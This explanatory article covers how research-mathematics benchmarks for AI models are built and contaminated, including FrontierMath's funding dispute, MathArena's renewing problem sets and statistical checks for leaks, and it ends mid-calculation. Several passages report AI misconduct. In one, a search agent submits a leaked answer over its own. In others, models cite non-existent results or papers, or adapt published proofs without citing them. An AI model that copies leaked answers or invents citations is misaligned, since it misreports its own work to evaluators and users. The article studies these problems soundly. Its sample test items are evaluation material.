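# Testing AI on research mathematics: how public, private, unpublished and open problems affect what a result shows

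## What does a result in research mathematics claim, and what can make the claim false?

Large language models now prove statements that professional mathematicians care about. Some developers and independent groups report a model's score on a set of test problems. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, found that the best of five AI systems answered nine of ten research problems correctly. Others announce that a model has solved an open problem, one that nobody had solved before. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had used its model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof in November 2026. What either kind of report shows depends on which problems the model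 faced, who had seen them before, and who or what graded the answers.

### Theorems, contests and research

A proof is an argument that derives a statement step by step from axioms and from results that already have proofs. A statement with a proof is a theorem. A lemma is a smaller theorem that serves as a step towards a larger one. A conjecture is a statement that someone believes but nobody has proved, and it may turn out false. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power (and likewise for other exponents above two). One line refutes it:

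27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

A computer search found the first such counterexample, as University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt recalled in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds mathematics tests. Once found, the four numbers can be checked with a pocket calculator. Most conjectures offer no such shortcut, because they assert something about infinitely many objects and, if true, need a general argument.

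Contest problems differ from research problems in more than difficulty. The people who set the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, already have a solution to each problem and know that a modest set of techniques is enough to solve it. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, Litt noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Researchers also have no finite list of techniques to try. For example, Litt told Epoch AI about a question he heard in a talk in 2016 and answered in 2024, using a result that other mathematicians had proved only in 2023.

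Research problems seemed to offer a solution to saturation, the bunching of test scores near the top. Contest and textbook problems had separated strong models from weak ones well enough for some years, but once every leading model gets almost everything right, the remaining differences depend a good deal on luck and on mistakes in the answer key. By January 2026, in Litt's account, practically every leading model had reached gold-medal standard on the latest Olympiad. Greg Burnham, in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), called the old test design obsolete: text questions that have easily graded answers and that a human expert can finish in several hours. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* describes the odds that a new test lasts more than a year as low and falling. Developers respond by switching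 tests, sometimes between two versions of the same model, and *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that this makes it difficult to compare model families.

### What a test consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of running and scoring models on them. Each model has a training cutoff, the date after which no new text entered its training data. Contamination means that a test problem, its solution or a close variant appears in the model's training data or in sources the model can look up. The definition includes lookup because many systems now search the web during an attempt and can find a solution posted after the cutoff.

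Contamination also comes in degrees. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum with the model reproducing a solution it has read at one end. Towards the other end, it recombines published techniques in a way that would pass for legitimate research if a person did it. Experts can find it hard to say where a given proof falls.

Most systems combine a model with a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, splits up the work and calls the model, often many times. In the October round of First Proof, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten problems for $36. A harness called ProofCouncil, which calls Astra together with several other models according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), answered nine for $1,888. A score therefore measures a combination of models, software and budget, even when the headline names only a model.

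The answer can take four forms. A final answer is a number or an expression, which a program compares with a stored one. This takes little time or money, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning or guessing. A written proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, which at present experts have to read. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that this is a much harder test than asking a second language model whether an argument looks convincing, though people must still make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem. Other tests ask for an object, such as Euler's four numbers, and use a program called a verifier to check that it has the required property.

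Problems fall into four kinds according to who can see them and who knows the answer.

| Kind of problem | Who can see the problem | Who knows the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anyone | RealMath |
| Private | The test's owner, sometimes its funder or contributors | The same people | FrontierMath |
| Solved but unpublished | The contributor and the organisers, then anyone once they release it | The contributor and the organisers, until they release the solution | First Proof |
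| Open | Usually anyone | Nobody, as far as those who list it know | FrontierMath Erdős |

According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), RealMath collects questions from papers that appeared after the training cutoff of the models being tested, and its makers intend to refresh it from time to time. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred hard problems with short final answers. A problem can change kind. A solved but unpublished problem becomes public when its solution goes online, and an open problem stops being open when somebody finds an old paper that settles it.

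### From a result to a claim

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) offers a template for the claims people argue about: some AI tools can, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and filling the blanks differently gives a different conjecture. Announcements tend to leave several of them empty. Tao complains that much of the public evidence omits the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing power and the degree of contamination, and that developers announce their successes but not their failures.

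A result supports a claim about ability only if five things hold:

1. The model had not met the solution.
2. It worked under the stated conditions.
3. The grading was right.
4. The reported cases represent all attempts.
5. The problems represent the ability claimed.

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that its model, working alone, proved eight out of ten research lemmas in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite structures such as networks. The developer concludes that the model can do 80% of the research in that field.

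Suppose that two of the eight proofs follow, in different notation, a doctoral thesis in the training data. Those two problems tested recall, and without them the score is six out of eight. Real cases are seldom this clear. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four systems solved one problem by adapting the proof of a similar result that the problem's contributor had already published. Mathematicians routinely adapt published proofs too, but they cite the earlier paper, which several of the AI solutions did not do.

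It then emerges that the model was stuck on another lemma until an employee suggested a line of attack. The proof is sound, but a model and an expert produced it together, so the count for a model "working alone" drops to five. In the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, entrants ran their own systems and the organisers did not verify how much people had helped. The organisers ran every test themselves in the second round.

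A referee then rereads the proofs and finds that one of them has only the phrase "by standard arguments" in place of its hardest step, which leaves four. Referees in First Proof's second round repeatedly found routine steps worked out in meticulous detail and the hardest ones passed over.

Now the developer admits that it tried forty lemmas and reported the ten that went best. The model had failed on the other thirty. Without the two contaminated problems, it solved four out of 38, or about 11%. A real release shows that a large number of solutions doesn't imply a high success rate. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems posed to the model at about 4,000. That is a success rate of roughly 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372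 as full solutions, so the rate for full solutions is about 6%. The release was still large, and Leech and colleagues wonder whether it was the biggest single day in the history of mathematics.

Finally, all forty lemmas turn out to concern the colouring of networks, and each has a proof of under five pages. Even if the 80% score had no other flaw, it would not show how well the AI does in geometry or on arguments that run to a hundred pages. For this reason, Bloom had criticised the use of his own website as a measure of AI progress. Its problems vary hugely in difficulty and importance, and many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked 68 of 652 open problems, judging their interest and difficulty himself. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that the selection leans towards his tastes. For example, seven of the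 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

The same five conditions apply to claims that models *cannot* do something. On FrontierMath Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored zero. These scores count only formal proofs produced within that budget. A model that finds a correct argument but fails to translate it into Lean gets no credit, and Adamczewski and Bloom say the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

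If the organisers fix the problems, the budget and the harness in advance and report every attempt, nobody can hide failures or slip in a hint. But as Adamczewski and Bloom observe, good procedure does nothing about contamination, which has to be addressed through the choice of problems. This explains the interest in private, unpublished and open problems.

### Proving statements and doing research

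All of these tests give the model a task that someone else has formulated. Abouzaid and colleagues divide mathematical research into choosing the questions, developing the definitions and theories needed to approach them, and proving the answers. They say their own test covers only the last part, which is the best specified and the easiest to measure. They illustrate the difference with the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. Before he could prove it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change. A test in the style of First Proof would give the model Thurston's and Hamilton's work and score it on only a piece of Perelman's.

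Most of the ten questions in the first round were lemmas from larger works, so answering one would complete only a small piece of the research. The organisers thought at the time that AI systems could not manage the main results of those works. The mathematicians put considerable effort into picking out the crucial lemmas, which the scores don't measure. Models solved more than half of the questions, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) likened the round to finishing graduate school. That comparison goes further than the test did, because a doctoral student usually has to help find the question.

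No experiment yet measures whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. In their report on the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for one, and they rank coming up with conjectures and definitions at least as high as proving. Tao likewise calls theory building at least as significant as problem solving.

Finding a proof can also take invention. In First Proof's second round, one system solved a problem about random differential equations in a way that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. Adamczewski and Bloom expect that a solution to any of their 68 problems would very probably contain important new ideas, but they warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small adjustment that everyone had missed. A solved problem is therefore some evidence of invention, but an expert has to read the proof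 to judge how much.

Litt has changed part of his view of AI's ability to do research mathematics. In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that he had seen none of the signs of high-quality research he was looking for: an interesting new definition, a question that showed taste, a conjecture about some new phenomenon, or the beginnings of a theory. He had also bet, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 no AI would produce on its own number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. He conceded in August, saying in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that this had not happened yet but that he expected it very soon. He said he had misjudged the speed of progress and had wrongly assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In his view, the models' best work still covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians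 do", and they made up for missing human skills with superhuman ones. A few weeks later, in the podcast conversation *Daniel Litt*, Li and Litt (2026) still listed theory building and finding the right questions among the models' weak points.

In the January interview, Litt also presumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need objects and theories that did not yet exist. Ten months later there was a proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean. We cannot learn from the computer check whether the proof contains such theories or whether none were needed.

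## How do public problems leak into a model, and can the leak be detected?

Programs that collect text for training language models can access public problems, so it is hard to establish that a model had not been exposed to a solution before the test. Solutions reach models by several routes, some of which leave hardly any trace.

### Routes through training

The simplest leak occurs when the training text contains a problem together with its solution. Contest problems are especially vulnerable because copies stay online for years. One item in Omni-MATH, a public collection of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, accidentally tests for such leaks. It asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament of November 2023. Nobody can work this out without the question sheets. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the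 Judge* (2026), by Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right answer. Unless it made a lucky guess, the model had been exposed to the sheets or the answer.

A leaked copy of a problem can be worded differently from the test version. The organisers of Math Kangaroo, an international school contest, choose problems jointly, and each country then translates and adapts them. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a test by translating the Albanian edition into English. Searching the training text for their English sentences would miss the Albanian originals and every other country's version.

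A variant with changed numbers is even harder to spot. One contest problem asks for the sum of the divisors of 9! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 9) that end in the digit 1. The answer is 103. Changing 9! to 11! makes the answer 1,236, but the method is still to factorise, discard everything divisible by 2 or 5, and list what remains. A model trained on the first solution needs only new arithmetic for the second. For this reason, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) argue in *MathArena* that altering old problems reduces contamination without eliminating it.

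Developers also train models further on tasks that resemble a test. This is contamination only if those tasks include a test problem or a close variant, but it affects what the score means either way. Dekoninck and colleagues used the programs that produce their tests to make almost 6,000 questions from older research papers, then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on another model's answers. Its score rose by 2.8 percentage points on questions with a final answer and by 10.6 points on judging whether statements were true. In an earlier experiment, reported in *RealMath* (2025), Zhang, Petrui and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 500 of their research questions and saw no improvement on the remaining 133. In an experiment in *JudgeAgent* (2025), training on the test questions themselves raised scores on those questions much more than on extended versions of them.

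A test can shape a model without entering its training text. If a developer compares several versions of a model on a public test and releases the one with the best score, the choice favours a version that happens to suit that test. Balunović and colleagues count this as contamination, although it falls outside the definition used here.

### Looking the answer up

Systems that search the web can find a problem's solution online during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened to three search agents from Perplexity. The researchers logged the pages the agents retrieved while answering three public tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from many academic fields. For about 3.4% of those questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers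 share datasets. In one logged case, the agent calculated its own answer, compared it with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the score on the whole exam by at most half a percentage point. Search as a whole had a far larger effect, roughly tripling one agent's score. Some of this gain comes from legitimate research and some may come from copies on other sites, but the two cannot be cleanly separated using the logs. Limiting search to pages from before the exam's release lowered the scores, which suggests that later copies and commentary had helped.

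Search engines' date filters are a poor safeguard against leaks. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Google's filter let through a page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's for 55%.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three grades of leak: a search result that points to the benchmark, a page with the question or its source but no answer, and a page with both question and answer. Across six medical tests, only pages with the answer consistently helped. On one set of questions from US medical licensing exams, an agent's accuracy rose from 8% to 90% in the step after it retrieved such a page. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer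 for 60 of the first 100 questions in that set, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

These rates may not apply to mathematics, since exam-preparation sites copy medical questions far more often than research theorems. But the answer to a question taken from a research paper always appears in at least one place, the paper itself.

### What a leak does to a score

The Gemini result shows that a large leak can have a small effect. Suppose that a share *c* of the problems is contaminated, and that a model solves each of these with probability *m* and each of the others with probability *a*. Its expected score is

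score = *cm* + (1 − *c*)*a*

Suppose a fraction *c* = 0.2 of the problems leaked, and the model solves *m* = 0.9 of those and *a* = 0.3 of the rest. Its score is 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42. If the leaked problems are otherwise as hard as the rest, the model would have scored 0.30 without the leak, so the leak added 12 percentage points. In general, it adds *c*(*m* − *a*). Gemini could already answer nearly everything, so *m* − *a* was tiny and even *c* = 0.6 hardly changed its score. The same leak could greatly inflate the score on a test of hard research problems, where *a* is low.

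The score alone cannot reveal *c*, because there is one equation and three unknowns. Even someone who knew that *m* = 0.9 could explain a score of 42% in many ways:

| Contaminated share *c* | Success on the other problems *a* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 42% |

A set of fresh problems of equal difficulty would narrow this down by measuring *a* directly. If the model scores 30% on the fresh set, the leak added 12 points, and since *m* cannot exceed 1, *c* must be at least 0.12/0.7, or about 17%. With small sets, however, chance alone can produce a gap this large. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular source of test problems, has 30 problems a year. With two sets of that size, the standard error of the difference between the scores is about 12 points, as large as the gap. Each set would need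 about 125 problems for the gap to reach two standard errors.

### Searching for copies and for signs of memory

The most direct check is to search the training text for the test problems. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, but they can search the web instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects. It entered the start of each question into a search engine and checked the text of the top five results. It counted a question as contaminated if that text contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this measure, 13.8% of all the questions were contaminated, and 18.1% of those in science and mathematics.

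The method misses paraphrases, translations and variants, so the true rate may be higher. It can also overestimate the rate, because a page may be on the web without having entered a model's training data, and a short mathematical answer such as "2" appears on many pages by coincidence.

Other methods look for signs that a model has memorized the problems. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. If it assigns a much higher probability to a problem's original wording than to careful paraphrases, it may have been trained on the original. A related test uses the order of the problems, which is arbitrary in most benchmark files. The tester compares the probability the model assigns to the published order with the probabilities it assigns to 99 random shuffles. If the model was never trained on the file, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to rank first, so the published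 order has a 1% chance of doing so.

Both tests need the model's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. A paraphrase may also be less probable than the original simply because it is clumsier, and the order test detects only copies of the file, so it misses problems scattered across forums. Neither test is much good at detecting reworded solutions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) estimated which documents known to be in a model's training data had most influenced its answers. The paper behind a question appeared among the most influential documents when the question was copied straight from it, but was much harder to find when a language model had rewritten the material into a new question.

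### Comparing old problems with new ones

Testers can also write new versions of the problems and see whether the score falls. GSM1k, from 2024, is a set of new school arithmetic problems in the style of an older public set, GSM8K. Han and colleagues cite it as evidence of contamination in a wide range of models. Other researchers changed the constants and variables in problems from the Putnam, a North American university contest, and models did worse on the changed versions. A lower score doesn't prove a leak, because the new version may be harder, and a steady score doesn't rule one out, because a model can apply a remembered method to new numbers.

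Research mathematics adds a further difficulty, because a small change can make a theorem false. One recent theorem concerns a game on a network of lamps, in which pressing a lamp switches it and all its neighbours. By the theorem, pressing every lamp once is the only way to turn all the lights off exactly when every lamp has an even number of neighbours and the number of matchings (sets of links in which no two share a lamp) is odd. Dekoninck and colleagues used a version with "perfect matchings", which include every lamp, instead of "matchings". A square of four lamps is a counterexample to their version. It has seven matchings (the empty one, four single links and two opposite pairs), but only the two pairs are perfect, so the number of perfect matchings is even. A tester who wants a true variant of a research theorem may therefore have to prove a new theorem.

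An easier check is to compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff. If it does worse on the later ones, the earlier ones may have leaked. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues applied this check to three models, and all three did better on papers from 2025, after their cutoffs, than on papers from 2022. The researchers thought it more likely that the models had trained on a lot of mathematics from just before their cutoffs, and so knew current research topics better, than that mathematics had become easier.

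Zhang, Dev and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,643 questions that a language model had written from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored on average 2.2 points *higher* on questions from after the cutoff. The researchers then blanked out words in the abstracts of papers from the same collection and asked three of the models to fill them in. All three did worse on the later papers, by 0.7 to 2.3 points according to the main grader. On abstracts from RealMath's papers, three older models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on the later ones. The same source material therefore looks contaminated or clean depending on how the tester phrases the question.

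A steady score across the cutoff therefore suggests that reading the earlier papers gave the model little advantage on these questions (in the formula, *m* was close to *a*), but it does not show that the model never read them. This is reassuring about the scores of 2025 models, though later models may retain more of what they read.

### Tests that renew themselves

Because detection is unreliable, some groups keep replacing their problems, trying to use ones that models have not yet trained on. For RealMath, a program turns theorems from new papers into questions. In one run, it extracted 14,747 theorems from 4,000 mathematics papers and kept the 407 that state a single exact value or formula. It converted these into questions and removed those with easy answers, which left 280. This excludes inequalities and statements that something exists, so the test covers under 3% of the theorems in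 the papers. The model being tested receives the paper's text up to the theorem. Introductions often announce the main result informally, which can leak the answer, so the program has to filter out such cases. In 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 49% of the questions from mathematics papers. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues estimated that they could add more than 70 questions a month.

MathArena, run by researchers in Zurich and Sofia, began by testing models on each new math contest as soon as the problems came out. Balunović and colleagues found strong signs that AIME 2024, which had long been public by then, had contaminated most leading models. By 2026 models were scoring near the maximum on the contests, and the team moved to research papers. It now maintains three problem sets.

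ArXivMath questions require final answers, and the set changes every month. A language model screens the abstracts of new papers and rejects about 95% of them, then reads the remaining papers in full and extracts questions. After a second automated check, a person reviews each candidate question. Each edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human work, and the team retires it after three months. The tested models may run mathematical software but have no internet access, because the source papers are public. Since August 2026, the selection has favoured questions that were open until the source paper answered them. Such questions made up 25 of the 57 in the August edition.

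| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |

These ArXivMath scores, from Dekoninck and colleagues, show how hard it is to detect a leak from monthly results. Kimi's score fell by 18.5 points between September and October, while GPT-6.1 Sol's hardly changed. A leak of September's papers could explain this, but so could an October edition that happened to be harder for Kimi. The drop could also be due to chance, since the 95% intervals for Kimi's two scores overlap. The team finds that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent.

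In BrokenArXiv, which is also monthly, models are asked to prove a claim that a new paper has refuted. A model earns full marks for pointing out that the claim is false and two-thirds for saying that it has no proof. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 80% and 86% on the three latest editions. The third set, ArXivLean, changes every quarter and requires a formal proof in Lean. Opus 5.5 led the September edition with 47%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 36%. A leaked final answer would be of little use on ArXivLean, but a model that remembered the published argument would still have an advantage.

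### What renewal does not fix

A theorem posted last week may follow from older papers. Its author may have combined two known results, or proved a conjecture that already stated the right value. In the second case, a model can answer correctly by repeating the conjecture, without knowing how to prove it. To detect such leaks, MathArena's original procedure had a language model read the whole paper and judge whether earlier work cited in it gave the answer away. This check cannot detect leaks from older papers that the authors did not know about and therefore did not cite. Even with a perfect check, evaluators would have to decide where to draw the line on the scale between copying a solution and recombining known techniques.

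A correct final answer can reveal little, as one question from December 2025 shows. The task was to find what share of the points in a network of one-way links must be deleted, in the worst case, to break every loop, if each point has at most four links. The answer is 3/7. About 90% of attempts gave 2/5, often citing "known results" that do not exist. None of the correct attempts contained a valid proof that 3/7 is always enough. One model, Gemini 3 Pro, cited a non-existent article whose title closely resembled that of the source paper. We can't tell from the output whether the model had picked up traces of the real paper or invented the obvious title for a paper on the subject.

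Older literature can also mislead a model. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol misjudged whether a statement was true in four answers, all about the same result. Each time it relied on a 1996 "theorem" that the source paper had just disproved with a counterexample.

If a mathematician used a model to find a theorem, a test based on that theorem may favour the same model. MathArena's original procedure discarded papers that mentioned AI use, but it could not detect undisclosed use. Renewing the problem set depends on steady funding, and the team skipped July 2026 because it had too little money to create and run that month's set.

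### The case for public problems

The main argument for publishing problems, despite the risk of leaks, is that outsiders can find the mistakes. Ballon and colleagues did not create Omni-MATH, but because it was public, a mathematician on their team could go through all 4,428 problems twice. The team edited 647 of them and marked 247 as unsuitable for automatic grading, many because a picture was missing or because the problem asked for a proof. Later they examined 100 answers on which two automatic graders disagreed and found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers.

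One of these problems asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals. But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 81 + 4 = 85. GPT-5 gave a more general answer that includes this pair, and the grader that followed its instructions marked it wrong. Private sets such as FrontierMath also contain errors, but only people with access can look for them.

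Outsiders can also find faults in how a test is run. MathArena originally limited models to 20 code runs per problem on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. A user pointed out that this probably held back some open models. After the team raised the limit to 200, one of those models, DeepSeek-v3.2, improved its score from 25% to 50%. Because MathArena publishes the models' full attempts, others can analyse them without paying to run the models again. A Stanford database, AIMS's *MathArena Platform*, collects attempts at 1,414 problems.

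Public benchmarks can leak because every published correction and worked solution may become training text. MathArena's short-lived editions limit the effect of such leaks, and they are much cheaper than Humanity's Last Exam, which needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors. They also rank models in much the same order as private problems written by experts. Across 28 models, Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between scores on ArXivMath and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A correlation this high is less surprising when the models range from weak to very strong, and it does not rule out that a leak has inflated some individual scores.

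## Does keeping the problems private protect a score?

Epoch AI tried to protect FrontierMath from contamination by keeping nearly all of its problems unpublished. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could read most of it, including solutions. Other companies receive the questions whenever Epoch AI tests a model on their servers. The reliability of a private score therefore depends on how these companies use the material they see.

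### How Epoch AI built the benchmark

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) worked with more than 60 mathematicians to write the problems in *FrontierMath*. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. The answers are large numbers or complicated objects such as matrices, which a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing. One published sample asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure. Epoch AI tested six leading models in November 2024, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

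Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in 2025. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, contributors to Tier 4 had to agree to communicate only through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and train on it. They earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025 to finish the set. One of them, Ken Ono, posed what he considered a good doctoral-level question and watched o4-mini solve it in about ten minutes. Because the payments favoured problems that o4-mini failed, the low early scores on Tier 4 partly reflected how Epoch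 AI collected the problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the standard set-up, in which a model can reason at length and run Python code but cannot search the web. The model submits a short program that returns the answer. FrontierMath originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. A revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of these are public, including two from Tier 4, which leaves 41 private problems in that tier.

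The best models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath's private Tier 4 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The same model scored 3% on the open problems of FrontierMath Erdős. On Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, whereas in early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 had reached 87% on Tiers 1 to 3.

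### The dispute of January 2025

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, when no earlier model had scored more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to OpenAI's involvement, and The Decoder covered it in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. According to the post, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

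Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder for the right to be open about its partnership with OpenAI, above all with the contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had many of the FrontierMath problems and solutions, and said it had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a held-out set, which it was still developing. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

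The verbal agreement is about training. McAleese's statement is broader, because guiding development would include using the scores to choose between versions of a model, but it applies to only two models. Outsiders can't check either assurance.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions for a held-out set of 50 problems.

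The Decoder reports that an agreement prevented Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's support until o3's launch. Epoch AI says the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true, since Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI in public but could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying. It told only some of them.

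There was similar confusion about the held-out set. Besiroglu referred to problems that OpenAI had not seen, but the clarification shows that Epoch AI was still finalising the set and that OpenAI would see the problem statements. So nobody could have checked o3's 25.2% against a finished held-out set when OpenAI announced it.

The later figures do fit together. A post from March 2025, which the social media aggregator Lightnews reproduces, puts the held-out set at 53 problems instead of 50. A year later, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* stated that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, which leaves 53. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions. For the original version of the benchmark, this gives the following picture:

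| What OpenAI could see | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public problems | 10 | 2 |
| Private problems with their solutions | 237 | 28 |
| Private problems without their solutions | 53 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | 50 |

Tier 4 has the stronger protection because Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of its held-out problems. Epoch AI also recruited more openly for Tier 4, telling prospective participants on the Berkeley meeting's website that OpenAI supported the project and could use all but the held-out problems for its evaluations.

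The contributors to the first three tiers had a grievance whether or not the access affected any score, because they had promised secrecy without knowing that an AI developer would own their problems. The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected to the secret payment and the privileged access, and wrote of the benchmark's "collapse". That word was premature as a description of the benchmark's standing, since OpenAI and its competitors were still being compared on FrontierMath in late 2026.

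Developers have continued to pay Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a client for the 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, and Google DeepMind and xAI as clients for model evaluations. Most of Epoch AI's income comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. There is some evidence that the payments have not bought favourable results, since Epoch AI published a much lower score for the released version of o3 than OpenAI had announced.

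### Testing the suspicion on held-out problems

If a model has memorised solutions that its developer could see, it should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI published this comparison for two OpenAI models. The counts for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and those for GPT-5.4 Pro are calculated from percentages that Epoch AI gave.

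| Model and tier | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had *not* seen. Fisher's exact test shows how surprising such a split would be if access made no difference. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems. If the held-out problems were as hard as the others and access had no effect, these 15 would be like a random draw from the 48, and on average 6.25 of them would be held-out problems. To get the probability that exactly ten are, count the ways of choosing ten from the 20 held-out problems and five from the other 28, then divide by the number of ways of choosing 15 from 48:

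C(20, 10) × C(28, 5) / C(48, 15) = 184,756 × 98,280 / 1,093,260,079,344 ≈ 0.017

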